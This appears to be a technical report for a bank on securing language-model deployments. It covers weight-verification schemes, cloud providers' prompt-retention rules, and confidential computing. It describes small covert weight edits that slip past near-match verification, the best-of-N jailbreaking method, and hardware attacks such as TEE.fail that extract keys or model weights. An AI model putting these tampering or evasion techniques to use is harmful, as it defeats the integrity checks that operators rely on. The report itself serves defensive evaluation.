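A verifier who cannot reproduce a file exactly might accept one that is nearly the same. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two untampered builds differed in about 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very small amounts. Random tampering usually produced larger changes, so a statistical test could distinguish it from normal variation if there was enough of it. But a verifier who did not know the build environment would have to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes.

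A careful attacker can change a model's output by editing only the weights for a single word. Liu and Tsai did this to make a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every edit was small enough to pass their tests. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so a bank cannot assume a file is safe because it nearly matches the original.

Checking randomly chosen parts of the file has a similar weakness. The GGUF types in the study store weights in blocks of 256. If someone has altered m of N blocks and a verifier rebuilds k random ones, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about

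1 − (1 − m/N)^k

Here 1 − m/N is the chance that one random block is clean, and (1 − m/N)^k is the chance that all k are clean. The formula assumes the verifier might pick the same block twice, so it slightly understates the chance of detection.

If 0.2% of the blocks are altered, the chance of detecting the change is about 18% with 100 checks and 63% with 500. It reaches 95% with 1,500 checks, which is still a small share of a file with millions of blocks.

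The number of checks needed depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. If the attacker alters 0.2% of the individual weights at random, about 40% of the blocks contain at least one change, and six checks give a 95% chance of detection. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would change as few blocks as possible. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker alters 100 of them, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks for the same chance of detection, and if the attacker alters only one, the verifier has to check 95% of the file.

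The verifier also needs the original weights for each block it checks. If the developer published only a single hash of the original file, the verifier has to download the whole file, about 14 GB for this model, to confirm that those weights are genuine. At that point, it makes more sense to rebuild everything than to check random blocks. Random checks also require settings that give every honest rebuilder the same result, since otherwise an unaltered block could fail the check.

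### Signatures for fine-tuned models

If the bank trains a model further on its loan files, the developer's signature no longer matches the weights. The bank can sign the new version itself, but an auditor may want to know which model the bank started from. CoSAI describes three levels of signing for such cases. The first protects the files, the second links the signatures of related models, and the third adds structured statements that software can check against a company's rules.

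A link of this kind is only a claim unless someone can compare the models. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, allows a partial comparison by signing a separate hash for each layer. Suppose a model has 40 layers and the bank retrains the last four. An auditor can confirm that the first 36 still match the developer's version. The auditor can also see that the other four have changed, but not what the changes do. If the bank retrains every layer, none of the hashes match, so they can't confirm the link.

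Adapters are easier to handle because they leave the base model unchanged. The bank can verify the developer's signature on the base model, then sign a manifest that lists both the base and the adapter, which prevents anyone from substituting another adapter later. If the bank merges the adapter into the weights, it loses the simple check on every layer the adapter changes.

Large models can also take a lot of computation to hash again after every update. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes reusing the hashes of parts that have not changed. Its method uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each block of data, then hashes those results in pairs until a single hash remains. In a tree with about a million blocks, a change to one block means recomputing that block's hash and the 20 above it, while the software can keep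 all the others.

### Checking a model as it loads

If a bank verifies a model on Monday and loads it on Friday, someone with access to the disk has time to change it in between. This concern is realistic, as Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models. Checking the files each time the server starts would shorten the gap, but someone could still change them after the check and before the weights reach the GPU.

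Sentry closes most of this gap by hashing the weights after they arrive in the GPU's memory. A GPU can hash thousands of blocks at once, whereas an ordinary hash works through a file in order. Hashing GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Sentry's fastest method was up to 269 times faster in a comparison using SHA3, which CPUs compute slowly. With SHA-256, which CPUs have special instructions for, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times faster on the study's main GPU.

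The fastest method also needed only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model. Another version first copied the whole model into one continuous area, so it needed enough memory for two copies. Signing one hash for the whole model took about 9 milliseconds, while signing separate hashes for every layer took up to 38 milliseconds.

GPT2-XL was the largest model in these tests and is small by current standards. Hashing a 100 GB model would take about five minutes at the slowest speed Gan and Ghodsi measured on an ordinary processor. A bank that restarts its server once a week can probably accept that delay, so Sentry is more useful to a company that loads models many times a day.

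Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the publisher has to sign hashes in Sentry's own format. It also assumes that the machine running the check is secure, because an intruder who controls the server could turn the check off. Sentry hashes only the weights, so in the earlier example with three files, the model would pass Sentry's check despite the altered chat template. The bank would still need an ordinary OMS check.

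Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose a similar check for GPUs from different makers. They say it cuts the time for a typical 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they do not link that claim to a specific model or GPU. Their example code hashes a file and then reopens it to load the model, so someone could replace the file between the two steps. The method is supposed to close this kind of gap. The full design depends on planned Intel hardware that would protect the connection between the processor and the GPU.

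Sharif's draft links signed records for the training data, the weights, the conversion, the server and each answer. The record for a converted model includes the hashes of the original and converted versions and the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so software can reject a model whose errors are unusually large. Liu and Tsai's small edits would probably pass this test. The draft also identifies the conversion program by its hash. A verifier can use the hash to recognize the program, but not to work out how to build an equivalent one for another processor.

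| Proposal | What it checks | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Tsai's protocol | That a converted file came from the stated inputs | 0.06% higher perplexity from the required setting; someone must repeat the conversion | Malicious inputs pass |
| Sentry | Weights in GPU memory, as a whole or by layer | 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model; 9 to 38 milliseconds to sign | Templates, configuration and code |
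| Spoczynski and Melara's method | Weights, with results reused after small changes | "Seconds" for 100 GB, without a named model or GPU | Full protection needs future hardware |
| Sharif's draft | Signed records from training data to answers | None given | Signed claims may be false |

If the bank can obtain the developer's signed full-precision model, it can verify the signature, convert the model itself, and test and sign the result without waiting for any of these proposals. This takes some computing time and requires the bank to trust its own conversion software, but it removes the stranger from the process.

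## Closed models hosted by a cloud provider

A bank that rents a closed model never receives the model's files, so it cannot convert them, scan them or sign an approved copy. On a managed model service, the cloud company holds the files. Amazon Bedrock, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a useful example because AWS has published how it separates developers from customers' data, and because it changed part of that arrangement in 2026.

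### Deployment accounts on Amazon Bedrock

An AWS account is a separate area of Amazon's cloud with its own storage, users and permissions. AWS's *Data protection* describes a special kind called a Model Deployment Account. Each developer has one in every Region (a geographic group of data centers) where Bedrock is available. A model gets there in three steps:

1. The developer delivers the model to AWS, including the software for running and training it.
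2. AWS makes its own complete copy of that software in the deployment account.
3. AWS's Bedrock team runs the model from this account, which the developer cannot enter.

The developer therefore cannot see customers' prompts, the model's answers or Bedrock's logs through this path. The bank could use models from several developers and still show its loan files to only one outside company.

The same arrangement leaves the developer dependent on AWS to keep the weights secret. The developer cannot inspect the account that holds them, so it could not see for itself whether an AWS employee or an intruder had copied them. If the model runs in ten Regions, there are ten such accounts. AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", meaning its own staff cannot reach customer data except in certain abuse cases. A developer would want a similar promise about its weights, and encrypting them while in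 use could make it less dependent on that promise.

### What changed with Claude Fable 5

AWS used to guarantee that it did not store Bedrock prompts or answers, share them with model developers or allow any human access to them (*Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*).

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted customers. To use either on Bedrock, a customer had to choose the provider_data_share setting. AWS explained in its launch post that Anthropic required 30 days' data retention and human review, and that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic still had no access to the deployment account, but AWS would now send the prompts out of it.

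The research firm Securosis objected that Bedrock was no longer a neutral broker between customers and developers, though the firm attributed the requirement to Anthropic. The new rule also overrode agreements that customers had negotiated for zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or answers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

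AWS has since replaced the rule. When Fable 5.1 arrived on September 1, it required a different setting, aws_review. *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, shows the change from the old setting. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* applies aws_review to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under this setting, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them.

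The old setting still works, although AWS says it does not share content with developers "today". That wording means AWS could resume sharing, and a bank that never changed the setting would already have given permission. The bank should switch to aws_review, as AWS recommends.

It is less clear what happened to prompts from the summer. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said AWS shared them with Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which describes a policy in force since June 9, says data retained on Bedrock stays in AWS. Anthropic may have revised its page after the change. A bank that used Fable 5 between June and September should ask both companies where its data went.

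The bank also has to check which product it is buying. AWS offers Fable 5.1 through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data, rather than AWS.

### How the retention settings work

Bedrock has five retention modes. The first four go from the strictest to the most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage and shares none |
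| default | The model's own policy applies; AWS may keep data for safety checks, but the developer does not receive it |
| aws_review | AWS may keep the data, and its staff may review it |
| provider_data_share | Formerly, sharing with the developer; AWS now handles it like aws_review |
| inherit | Nothing at this level; the setting at the next level applies |

A customer can choose a mode for a project or for a whole account. Bedrock then uses this rule:

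effective mode = the first value other than "inherit" in (project, account, model default)

Suppose the bank wants to use Fable 5.2, which requires at least aws_review.

| Project setting | Account setting | Effective mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | none | none | Bedrock refuses the request |
| aws_review | none | aws_review | The model answers, and AWS keeps the data |
| inherit | aws_review | aws_review | The model answers, and AWS keeps the data |
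| none | aws_review | none | Bedrock refuses the request |

As the second row shows, a project can choose a looser setting even when the account's setting is strict. Each account setting applies to only one Region, so choosing "none" in Virginia has no effect in Stockholm. Projects exist only on the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses that receive requests), and the older endpoint always uses the account's setting.

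The mode sets what the customer permits AWS to keep, but what AWS actually keeps depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, allows "none", so AWS keeps nothing from it even in an account set to aws_review. Before using a model, the bank can query the newer endpoint for the modes that model allows.

To stop individual teams from loosening the rules, the bank can use a service control policy, which limits what every account in an organization may do. AWS publishes two example policies. One blocks every mode other than "none". The other allows AWS to keep data for automated checks but blocks the two modes that permit human review. The two endpoints use different permission names, so the bank's policy has to cover both.

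AWS's own rules cast doubt on its claim that the first example ensures that no data is ever retained. The policy only blocks changes to settings, so an account that nobody has configured stays at "inherit" and follows each model's default, which may allow storage. The bank therefore also has to set "none" in every Region it uses and look for projects that someone set to a looser mode before the policy existed.

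### Exceptions to the retention rules

Some customers can use Fable without retention. AWS decides this with the developer for each account and model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program get zero retention until December 31, 2026, after which the 30-day rule applies to them too.

For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. For all models, AWS may store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and may report them to the authorities.

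AWS's two pages differ on how much Fable traffic its staff may read. One allows them to review any request, while the other allows them to review only flagged traffic. The bank should ask for the narrower terms in its contract.

### The case for keeping prompts, and the objection

Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, 300 of them give about a 78% chance of at least one success. A filter that examines each request alone and then discards it may detect nothing unusual, but a stored record would show 300 versions of the same question.

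Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals have used customers' stolen credentials, and that such use is hard to detect without comparing current traffic with normal behavior. The bank could therefore benefit from monitoring it did not ask for.

But 30 days of loan files are also a valuable target. Many regulated firms told Anthropic that they found it difficult to use models with data retention. Rules may limit who can see certain information, and a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its customers and change contracts. If the bank already uses AWS, keeping the data there avoids adding another company, but outsiders may still be able to read the files.

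Anthropic's response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the monitoring records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems check the records for signs of misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records. Each protection is optional, so the bank would have to turn on the ones it needs.

The program moves the stored copy, but Anthropic's software still has access to the prompts. One customer quoted in the announcement describes the arrangement as keeping custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The praise in the announcement comes mostly from firms that helped design the program or plan to use it, and none of it reports results from regular use. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described a rollout in phases. If the program is not ready for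 the bank by the end of the year, the bank may have to choose between accepting the 30-day rule and using an older model.

### How Microsoft and Google differ

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the division of responsibility depends on who made the model. Microsoft itself runs what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, and says OpenAI receives no prompts or answers. If Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, and authorized Microsoft employees may then review it too. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are based there.

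The bank finds Claude in the same Azure catalog and pays for it on the same bill, but Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic remains the seller and operator, and processes the data as an independent company. The customer chooses whether to send prompts to a model running on Azure's machines or on Anthropic's infrastructure, which may be outside Azure.

Hosting a model on Azure does not determine which company a bank needs a data agreement with. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, quotes an engineer who says that, for this reason, OpenAI's models are "much easier to get approved" in German companies. It also reports that the Swedish endpoint for Claude uses a "Global Standard" deployment, which can process requests in the United States. A European bank using that endpoint could easily assume, wrongly, that its loan files will stay in Europe.

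Google applies different rules to different groups of models. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may store suspicious prompts from customers on its standard online terms for up to 90 days, and its employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement, which a large bank would probably have, are exempt by default.

The "Advanced AI" group contains other developers' most capable models, including every version of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google keeps logs of all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Google and the developers use automated tools to search them. Google also says that customers must allow data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that retained data stays in Google's cloud, so the bank should get a written answer before sending loan files.

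Google normally keeps the Advanced AI logs in the region the customer chose. But Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says the logs for OpenAI's flagship models go to storage in the United States. To avoid this, a customer can apply for zero retention, which OpenAI must approve. Any approval the bank already has for OpenAI's own API does not count.

A customer who wants a provider to retain no data may have to take several steps. For its Gemini models, Google caches customers' data for up to 24 hours to speed up later answers, sometimes in persistent storage, unless the customer turns caching off. Another feature stores conversations by default. If a model uses Google Search to support an answer, Google keeps the search queries for up to three days, and customers cannot prevent this.

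The table gives the default arrangements for several models. Negotiated exceptions can change them.

| Model and cloud | Operator | What the operator keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on AWS | AWS | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse images | AWS staff, for those images |
| Claude Fable on AWS | AWS | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| OpenAI's closed models on AWS | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems |
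| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Samples of suspicious traffic | Microsoft staff |
| Claude Fable on Azure | Anthropic | All traffic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days; cached data, up to 24 hours | Google staff, under the online terms |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged; Anthropic, through required sharing |
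| OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days, in the United States | Google staff, if flagged |

### What can change without notice

Cloud companies announce how long they will offer a model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists June 9, 2027 as the earliest date the company may withdraw the model, after at least six months as a "legacy" model. Google Cloud promises to offer it until at least June 8, 2027. The bank can use these dates to plan when to replace the model.

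A promise to keep a model available does not guarantee that everything about it will stay the same. AWS controls the serving software, and the developer can adjust the safety filters. Changes to either could affect the bank's summaries even if the model keeps its name.

Prompts that trigger Fable 5's safeguards can go to a different model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. Loan summaries are unlikely to trigger the safeguards, but the bank should record which model produced each answer if the service reports it.

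Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out its version. Microsoft's *Data and Privacy* explains that a model cannot look up its own version, so its answer would be correct only by luck. Microsoft tells customers to check the deployment page in their account. That page gives the version Microsoft has assigned, and the bank would need to test the model's behavior to look for differences.

The rules for data can change faster than the model. Within three months of Fable 5's release, AWS replaced a rule that sent prompts to Anthropic with one that kept them at AWS. This change favored customers, but later changes may not. The bank can reduce the risk by putting the rules in its contract and keeping dated copies of the documentation.

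### Who holds the bank's fine-tuned weights

If the bank fine-tunes a closed model on its loan files, the resulting model contains both the developer's secrets and the bank's. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, AWS creates a private copy of the model for the customer. AWS can do this without the developer because it also copied the developer's training software into the deployment account.

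Microsoft likewise reserves a fine-tuned Azure Direct Model for the customer whose data was used to fine-tune it. The model stays in the customer's part of Azure, and the customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft also tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers, but records only whether each model passed.

Both companies encrypt stored data, and the bank can have some control over the keys. On AWS, it can use the Key Management Service, which stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. Microsoft always encrypts stored data with its own keys, and customers can add a key they manage. If the bank withdraws its key, the stored model should become unreadable.

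Encryption keys controlled by the customer are useful when a contract ends, but Microsoft's encryption protects fine-tuned models only while they are not in use. Customer keys also may not cover everything a service stores. On Google Cloud, for example, they do not cover the abuse logs or the persistent part of the cache.

Neither AWS's security page nor Microsoft's data page describes a way to download a fine-tuned closed model. A developer would have good reason to forbid such downloads, since the full file would reveal the base model's weights in slightly changed form. An adapter would reveal much less, but the customer could not use it without the base model.

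The bank therefore depends more on the cloud company than it would with an ordinary rented model. It cannot hash the fine-tuned weights or scan them for backdoors, and it may lose them when the developer retires the base model. It should keep its training examples, settings and test results so that it can repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

### Access policies, private links and logs

The cloud company secures its data centers and the service, but the bank has to decide who may use the model. AWS calls this division shared responsibility. On AWS, the bank sets permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM). It might allow only the loan system to call the model, and only two administrators to change the retention mode. AWS also recommends a second login factor for every account.

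On Google Cloud, the bank should restrict who can accept Google's Advanced AI terms. Someone has to accept them once for each project, and the standard administrator role for the AI platform includes that permission. A project administrator could therefore commit the bank to 30 days of logging. Google advises limiting this permission or blocking the models concerned.

AWS PrivateLink carries prompts from the bank's private cloud network to Bedrock without using the public internet. AWS also requires encryption in transit. Google has a related control that sets a boundary around cloud resources, which can help prevent data from leaving, according to SecurityBrief US.

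AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, records activity by users and software in the bank's account. If someone changes the retention mode, the bank can find out who did it and when. The record is less useful if a criminal has stolen an employee's credentials, because the activity appears under that employee's name.

The bank may also want a record of the prompts and answers themselves, for example to investigate a wrong loan summary. Google can write them to a database table that the customer chooses, but leaves this feature off by default. Turning it on creates another copy of the loan files, which the bank has to protect and eventually delete.

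Sensitive information can also be exposed through names and tags. AWS warns customers not to put confidential details in them, because they may appear in billing or diagnostic logs. If the bank named a project after a borrower, those logs could reveal that person's dealings with the bank, even under zero retention.

### What the bank can verify

The bank can test some of the controls itself. If it sets the retention mode to "none" and then calls Fable 5.2, Bedrock should return an error. The bank can also call the model from an account without permission and confirm that the call fails, then check that both attempts appear in its logs.

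Microsoft and Google let customers confirm an exemption from storage. In Azure, the properties of the bank's AI resource include ContentLogging with the value "false" if Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. In Google Cloud, a banner on the model's page confirms zero retention for OpenAI's flagship models.

These checks show what the cloud company has configured, but the bank gets the results from the company it is checking. A software error could make a server write prompts to disk even while it reports "false". The bank has no access to that disk and would probably not find out.

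| Question | What the bank can check | What it has to accept from others |
|---|---|---|
| Who at the bank can use the model? | Permissions, failed test calls and logs | That the service enforces permissions in every case |
| Does the service keep prompts? | The setting, and errors from blocked models | That storage matches the setting, and that deletion happens on time |
| Can the developer read prompts? | The documentation and contract | That the developer really has no access |
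| Can the host's staff read prompts? | The documentation and contract | That staff follow the review rules |
| Which model is running? | The name on the deployment page, and its behavior in tests | That the files are the ones the developer delivered |
| Is the fine-tuned copy private? | Permissions and key settings in its own account | That no other copy exists |

For the items in the last column, the bank relies on contracts and outside auditors. AWS lists SOC reports and FedRAMP High among Bedrock's credentials. In a SOC report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls, and FedRAMP is the US government's approval program for cloud services. Both are better evidence than AWS's own claims because someone outside the company has examined its controls. But an audit covers particular systems over a particular period, so the bank has to check that the report covers Bedrock and is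 recent enough to include the 2026 retention rules.

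## Hardware protection for weights and prompts in use

The bank relies mostly on contracts and audits as evidence that a cloud company keeps its loan files private. Confidential computing, which protects data in memory while a program uses it, lets the bank replace some of that evidence with its own check. A developer can also use it to put a closed model on the bank's own server without revealing the weights.

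### Why other encryption stops too early

Encryption on disk and in transit does not protect the weights or prompts while an ordinary server is running the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the weights, the prompt, the answer and the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far, as readable in the server's memory and on the connections between its chips. Anyone who controls the host's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can copy all of this data.

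A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole operating system, and the host's software never has the keys to its encrypted memory. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models also need GPUs, so NVIDIA has added a confidential mode that extends the protection to its GPUs.

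### From a measured start to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a closed model on a server that someone else controls. The developer first encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The usual sequence is then as follows:

1. The processor starts the virtual machine in encrypted memory and hashes each piece of software as it loads. It combines the hashes into a measurement, using the rule: new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next piece).
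2. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement. The report also includes a random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The GPU signs a report of its own.
3. The verifier, a program run by the developer or a company it trusts, checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA. It also checks that the hardware has its security updates and that the measurement matches the approved software.
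4. If everything matches, the developer's system encrypts the key for the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the key, then the weights, inside its protected memory.
6. The processor encrypts the weights again for the trip to the GPU. The encrypted data passes through ordinary memory, where the host could copy it but not read it. On NVIDIA's B200, traffic between GPUs is also encrypted.

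Steps 2 and 3 are remote attestation. If an administrator adds a line to the serving software to save the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the developer's system withholds the key, so the administrator still has only the encrypted weights.

Like a signature, attestation does not show that the approved software is safe. If that software has a flaw that lets a user extract the weights, the measurement will still match.

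### Whom each party still has to trust

The bank and the developer each gain protection from whoever runs the server, but they have to trust the chipmakers instead.

| Who needs protection | What it protects | Who can no longer simply read it | Whom it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank using a cloud server | Prompts and answers | The cloud company's system administrators | Chipmakers, the software in the virtual machine, the verifier, and people with physical access |
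| Developer using a cloud server | Weights | The cloud company's system administrators | Chipmakers, its own software, the verifier, and people with physical access |
| Developer using the bank's server | Weights | The bank's system administrators | Chipmakers, its own software, the verifier, and bank staff who can open the server |

Chipmakers' hardware protections can also fail, and the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several attacks on them. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google found that a weakness in AMD's signature check allowed attackers to load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with an update, so the verifier has to check whether the update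 is installed as well as checking the measurement.

### How much speed the protection costs

In recent measurements, hardware protection reduced speed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. The percentages in the table show how much less work the same hardware did with protection switched on.

| Study | GPU | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
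| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Serving software as shipped | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language model inference | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the instructions the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The GPU's own calculations were hardly affected. In an artificial test, each step of generating text needed 181 of these instructions, and confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as one unit, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

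A bank that measures a loss of 35% should therefore check its software settings before buying more hardware. Using more GPUs than the model needs also adds overhead, because the GPUs exchange more encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and also published the slow results. They did not measure how long attestation and startup take.

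For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a protected server from Google Cloud. They report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the protected speed, so these figures are also the extra capacity the bank would need to do the same work. The first token of an answer took 21.8% to 27.8% longer to arrive. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without protection, so a test under light load could overstate the server's capacity.

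In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found a smaller loss of speed than Wang and colleagues did on the same type of GPU, and the loss shrank with larger inputs and more requests processed together. Differences in software and workload may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks a machine's startup software, so they measured speed on a setup that was not fully secured.

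### Gemini on the bank's own server

Google Distributed Cloud lets an organization run Google's software in its own building. In the connected version, Google manages the software while the customer buys and maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Prompts stay on the customer's local network.

The hardware has to match a configuration Google has certified. Google Cloud specifies a Dell XE9680 server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors, 2 TB of memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The bank would give Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician would visit to install the software.

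Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines. The bank also has to subscribe to an Intel service that provides certificates for genuine processors, and give Google the access keys. Google uses Intel's attestation technology to check the virtual machines and the software around them. These checks require a constant internet connection and regular messages, known as a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

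The shutdown limits how long someone can use a stolen or disconnected server, but it also makes the bank's model depend on a connection to Google. A two-hour internet failure would stop the loan summaries for about an hour and a half, even though the model and the loan files are in the building. A second internet line would reduce that risk, but it would not help if the fault were at Google.

The protection also prevents the bank from inspecting the virtual machine's memory, which makes it harder to see what Google's software does with the prompts. The bank can still restrict which internet addresses the server contacts and watch how much data leaves. It could see an unexpectedly large upload, but would have trouble recognizing a small amount of customer data inside encrypted traffic.

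The connected version entered public preview in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). As of June 2026, the notes listed no later release. At launch, deployments sometimes failed for no stated reason, and the customer had to renew a service key every 14 days. A bank that depends on the system every day should ask whether Google has fixed these problems.

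### Running without an internet connection

The air-gapped version has no connection to the internet or to Google. According to Sambi (2026), *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, it runs on hardware supplied by Google, while connected customers use their own. A disconnected server cannot send Google a heartbeat, so either something on site must check the server or Google must rely on a check made before delivery. Sambi does not say which method Google uses.

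In a third arrangement, sold by the AI hardware hosting company Cirrascale, Gemini runs on a single air-gapped Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the server (VentureBeat, *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). To install a new model, the owner briefly connects the server to Google over a private link. A customer who cannot allow any connection gets a replacement server instead. Cirrascale also offers a connected version.

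Cirrascale's chief executive told VentureBeat that the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. That would stop a thief from finding the weights on a disk. But if this is literally true, a disconnected server would need another way to reload the model after a power failure. An encrypted copy on disk would solve this, and Google's certified server has drives for the virtual machines' data. The security of the weights would then depend on who can obtain the key.

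The available models also differ:

| Version | Hardware | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | The customer's certified server | Gemini 2.5 Flash in the June 2026 documentation; newer Flash models in preview on Blackwell GPUs |
| Air-gapped | Supplied by Google | Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, without version numbers |
| Cirrascale's server | Owned by Cirrascale or the customer | "Full blown Gemini", without a version number |

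SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, so the documentation for the connected version still listed no newer model in June 2026. Sambi announced newer Flash models in April 2026, but they were for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and the documented server has the older H200s. The list for the air-gapped version comes from Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which covers authorization for the US Department of Defense. Before buying a server, the bank should have Google name the exact model in the contract and state how long updates will continue.

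### Hiding prompts from the cloud operator

If the bank sends prompts to a cloud server, it needs the same assurance in reverse, that the company running the server cannot read its loan files. Ordinary encryption in transit often ends at a web server or at a load balancer, which divides requests among machines. After that point, the operator's systems can read the prompt.

Google's Confidential Space is a protected environment for data that several parties do not want to show each other. Lugani and Haridas (2025), in *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI*, say it means customers do not have to trust the operator. Confidential Space was generally available on Intel TDX in May 2025, and a preview for H100 GPUs was due soon. Google Cloud has also released the open-source Prompt Encryption SDKs, which encrypt each prompt on the customer's computer and keep it encrypted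 until it is inside the TEE, and the answer is encrypted on its way back.

The bank's program should check the attestation report before it encrypts anything. The bank also needs to know what the attested software does, because software that saved prompts or sent copies elsewhere could still produce a valid report. Outsiders can read the source code of Google's encryption tools, but they also need to examine the software that processes the decrypted prompt.

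Apple makes more of this software available to outsiders in Private Cloud Compute, its service that runs larger models for iPhones and Macs. It publishes the server software and records the software's measurements in a public log. A device sends its request only to servers whose reports match an entry in the log. Apple therefore cannot secretly run a different version for customers, although a researcher could still overlook a flaw in the published one.

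Hiding prompts in this way conflicts with rules such as the 30-day retention of Claude Fable's traffic. If an operator cannot read prompts, its staff cannot review them unless the software inside the TEE makes an exception. The bank would then have to know exactly when that exception applies.

### How TEE.fail obtained Intel's signing keys

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of protected servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server and exposes the signals passing through. They recorded those signals with an old logic analyzer. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

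An interposer sees only encrypted data. But Intel's TDX encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an observer can notice when a value repeats. The researchers used this to steal a signing key:

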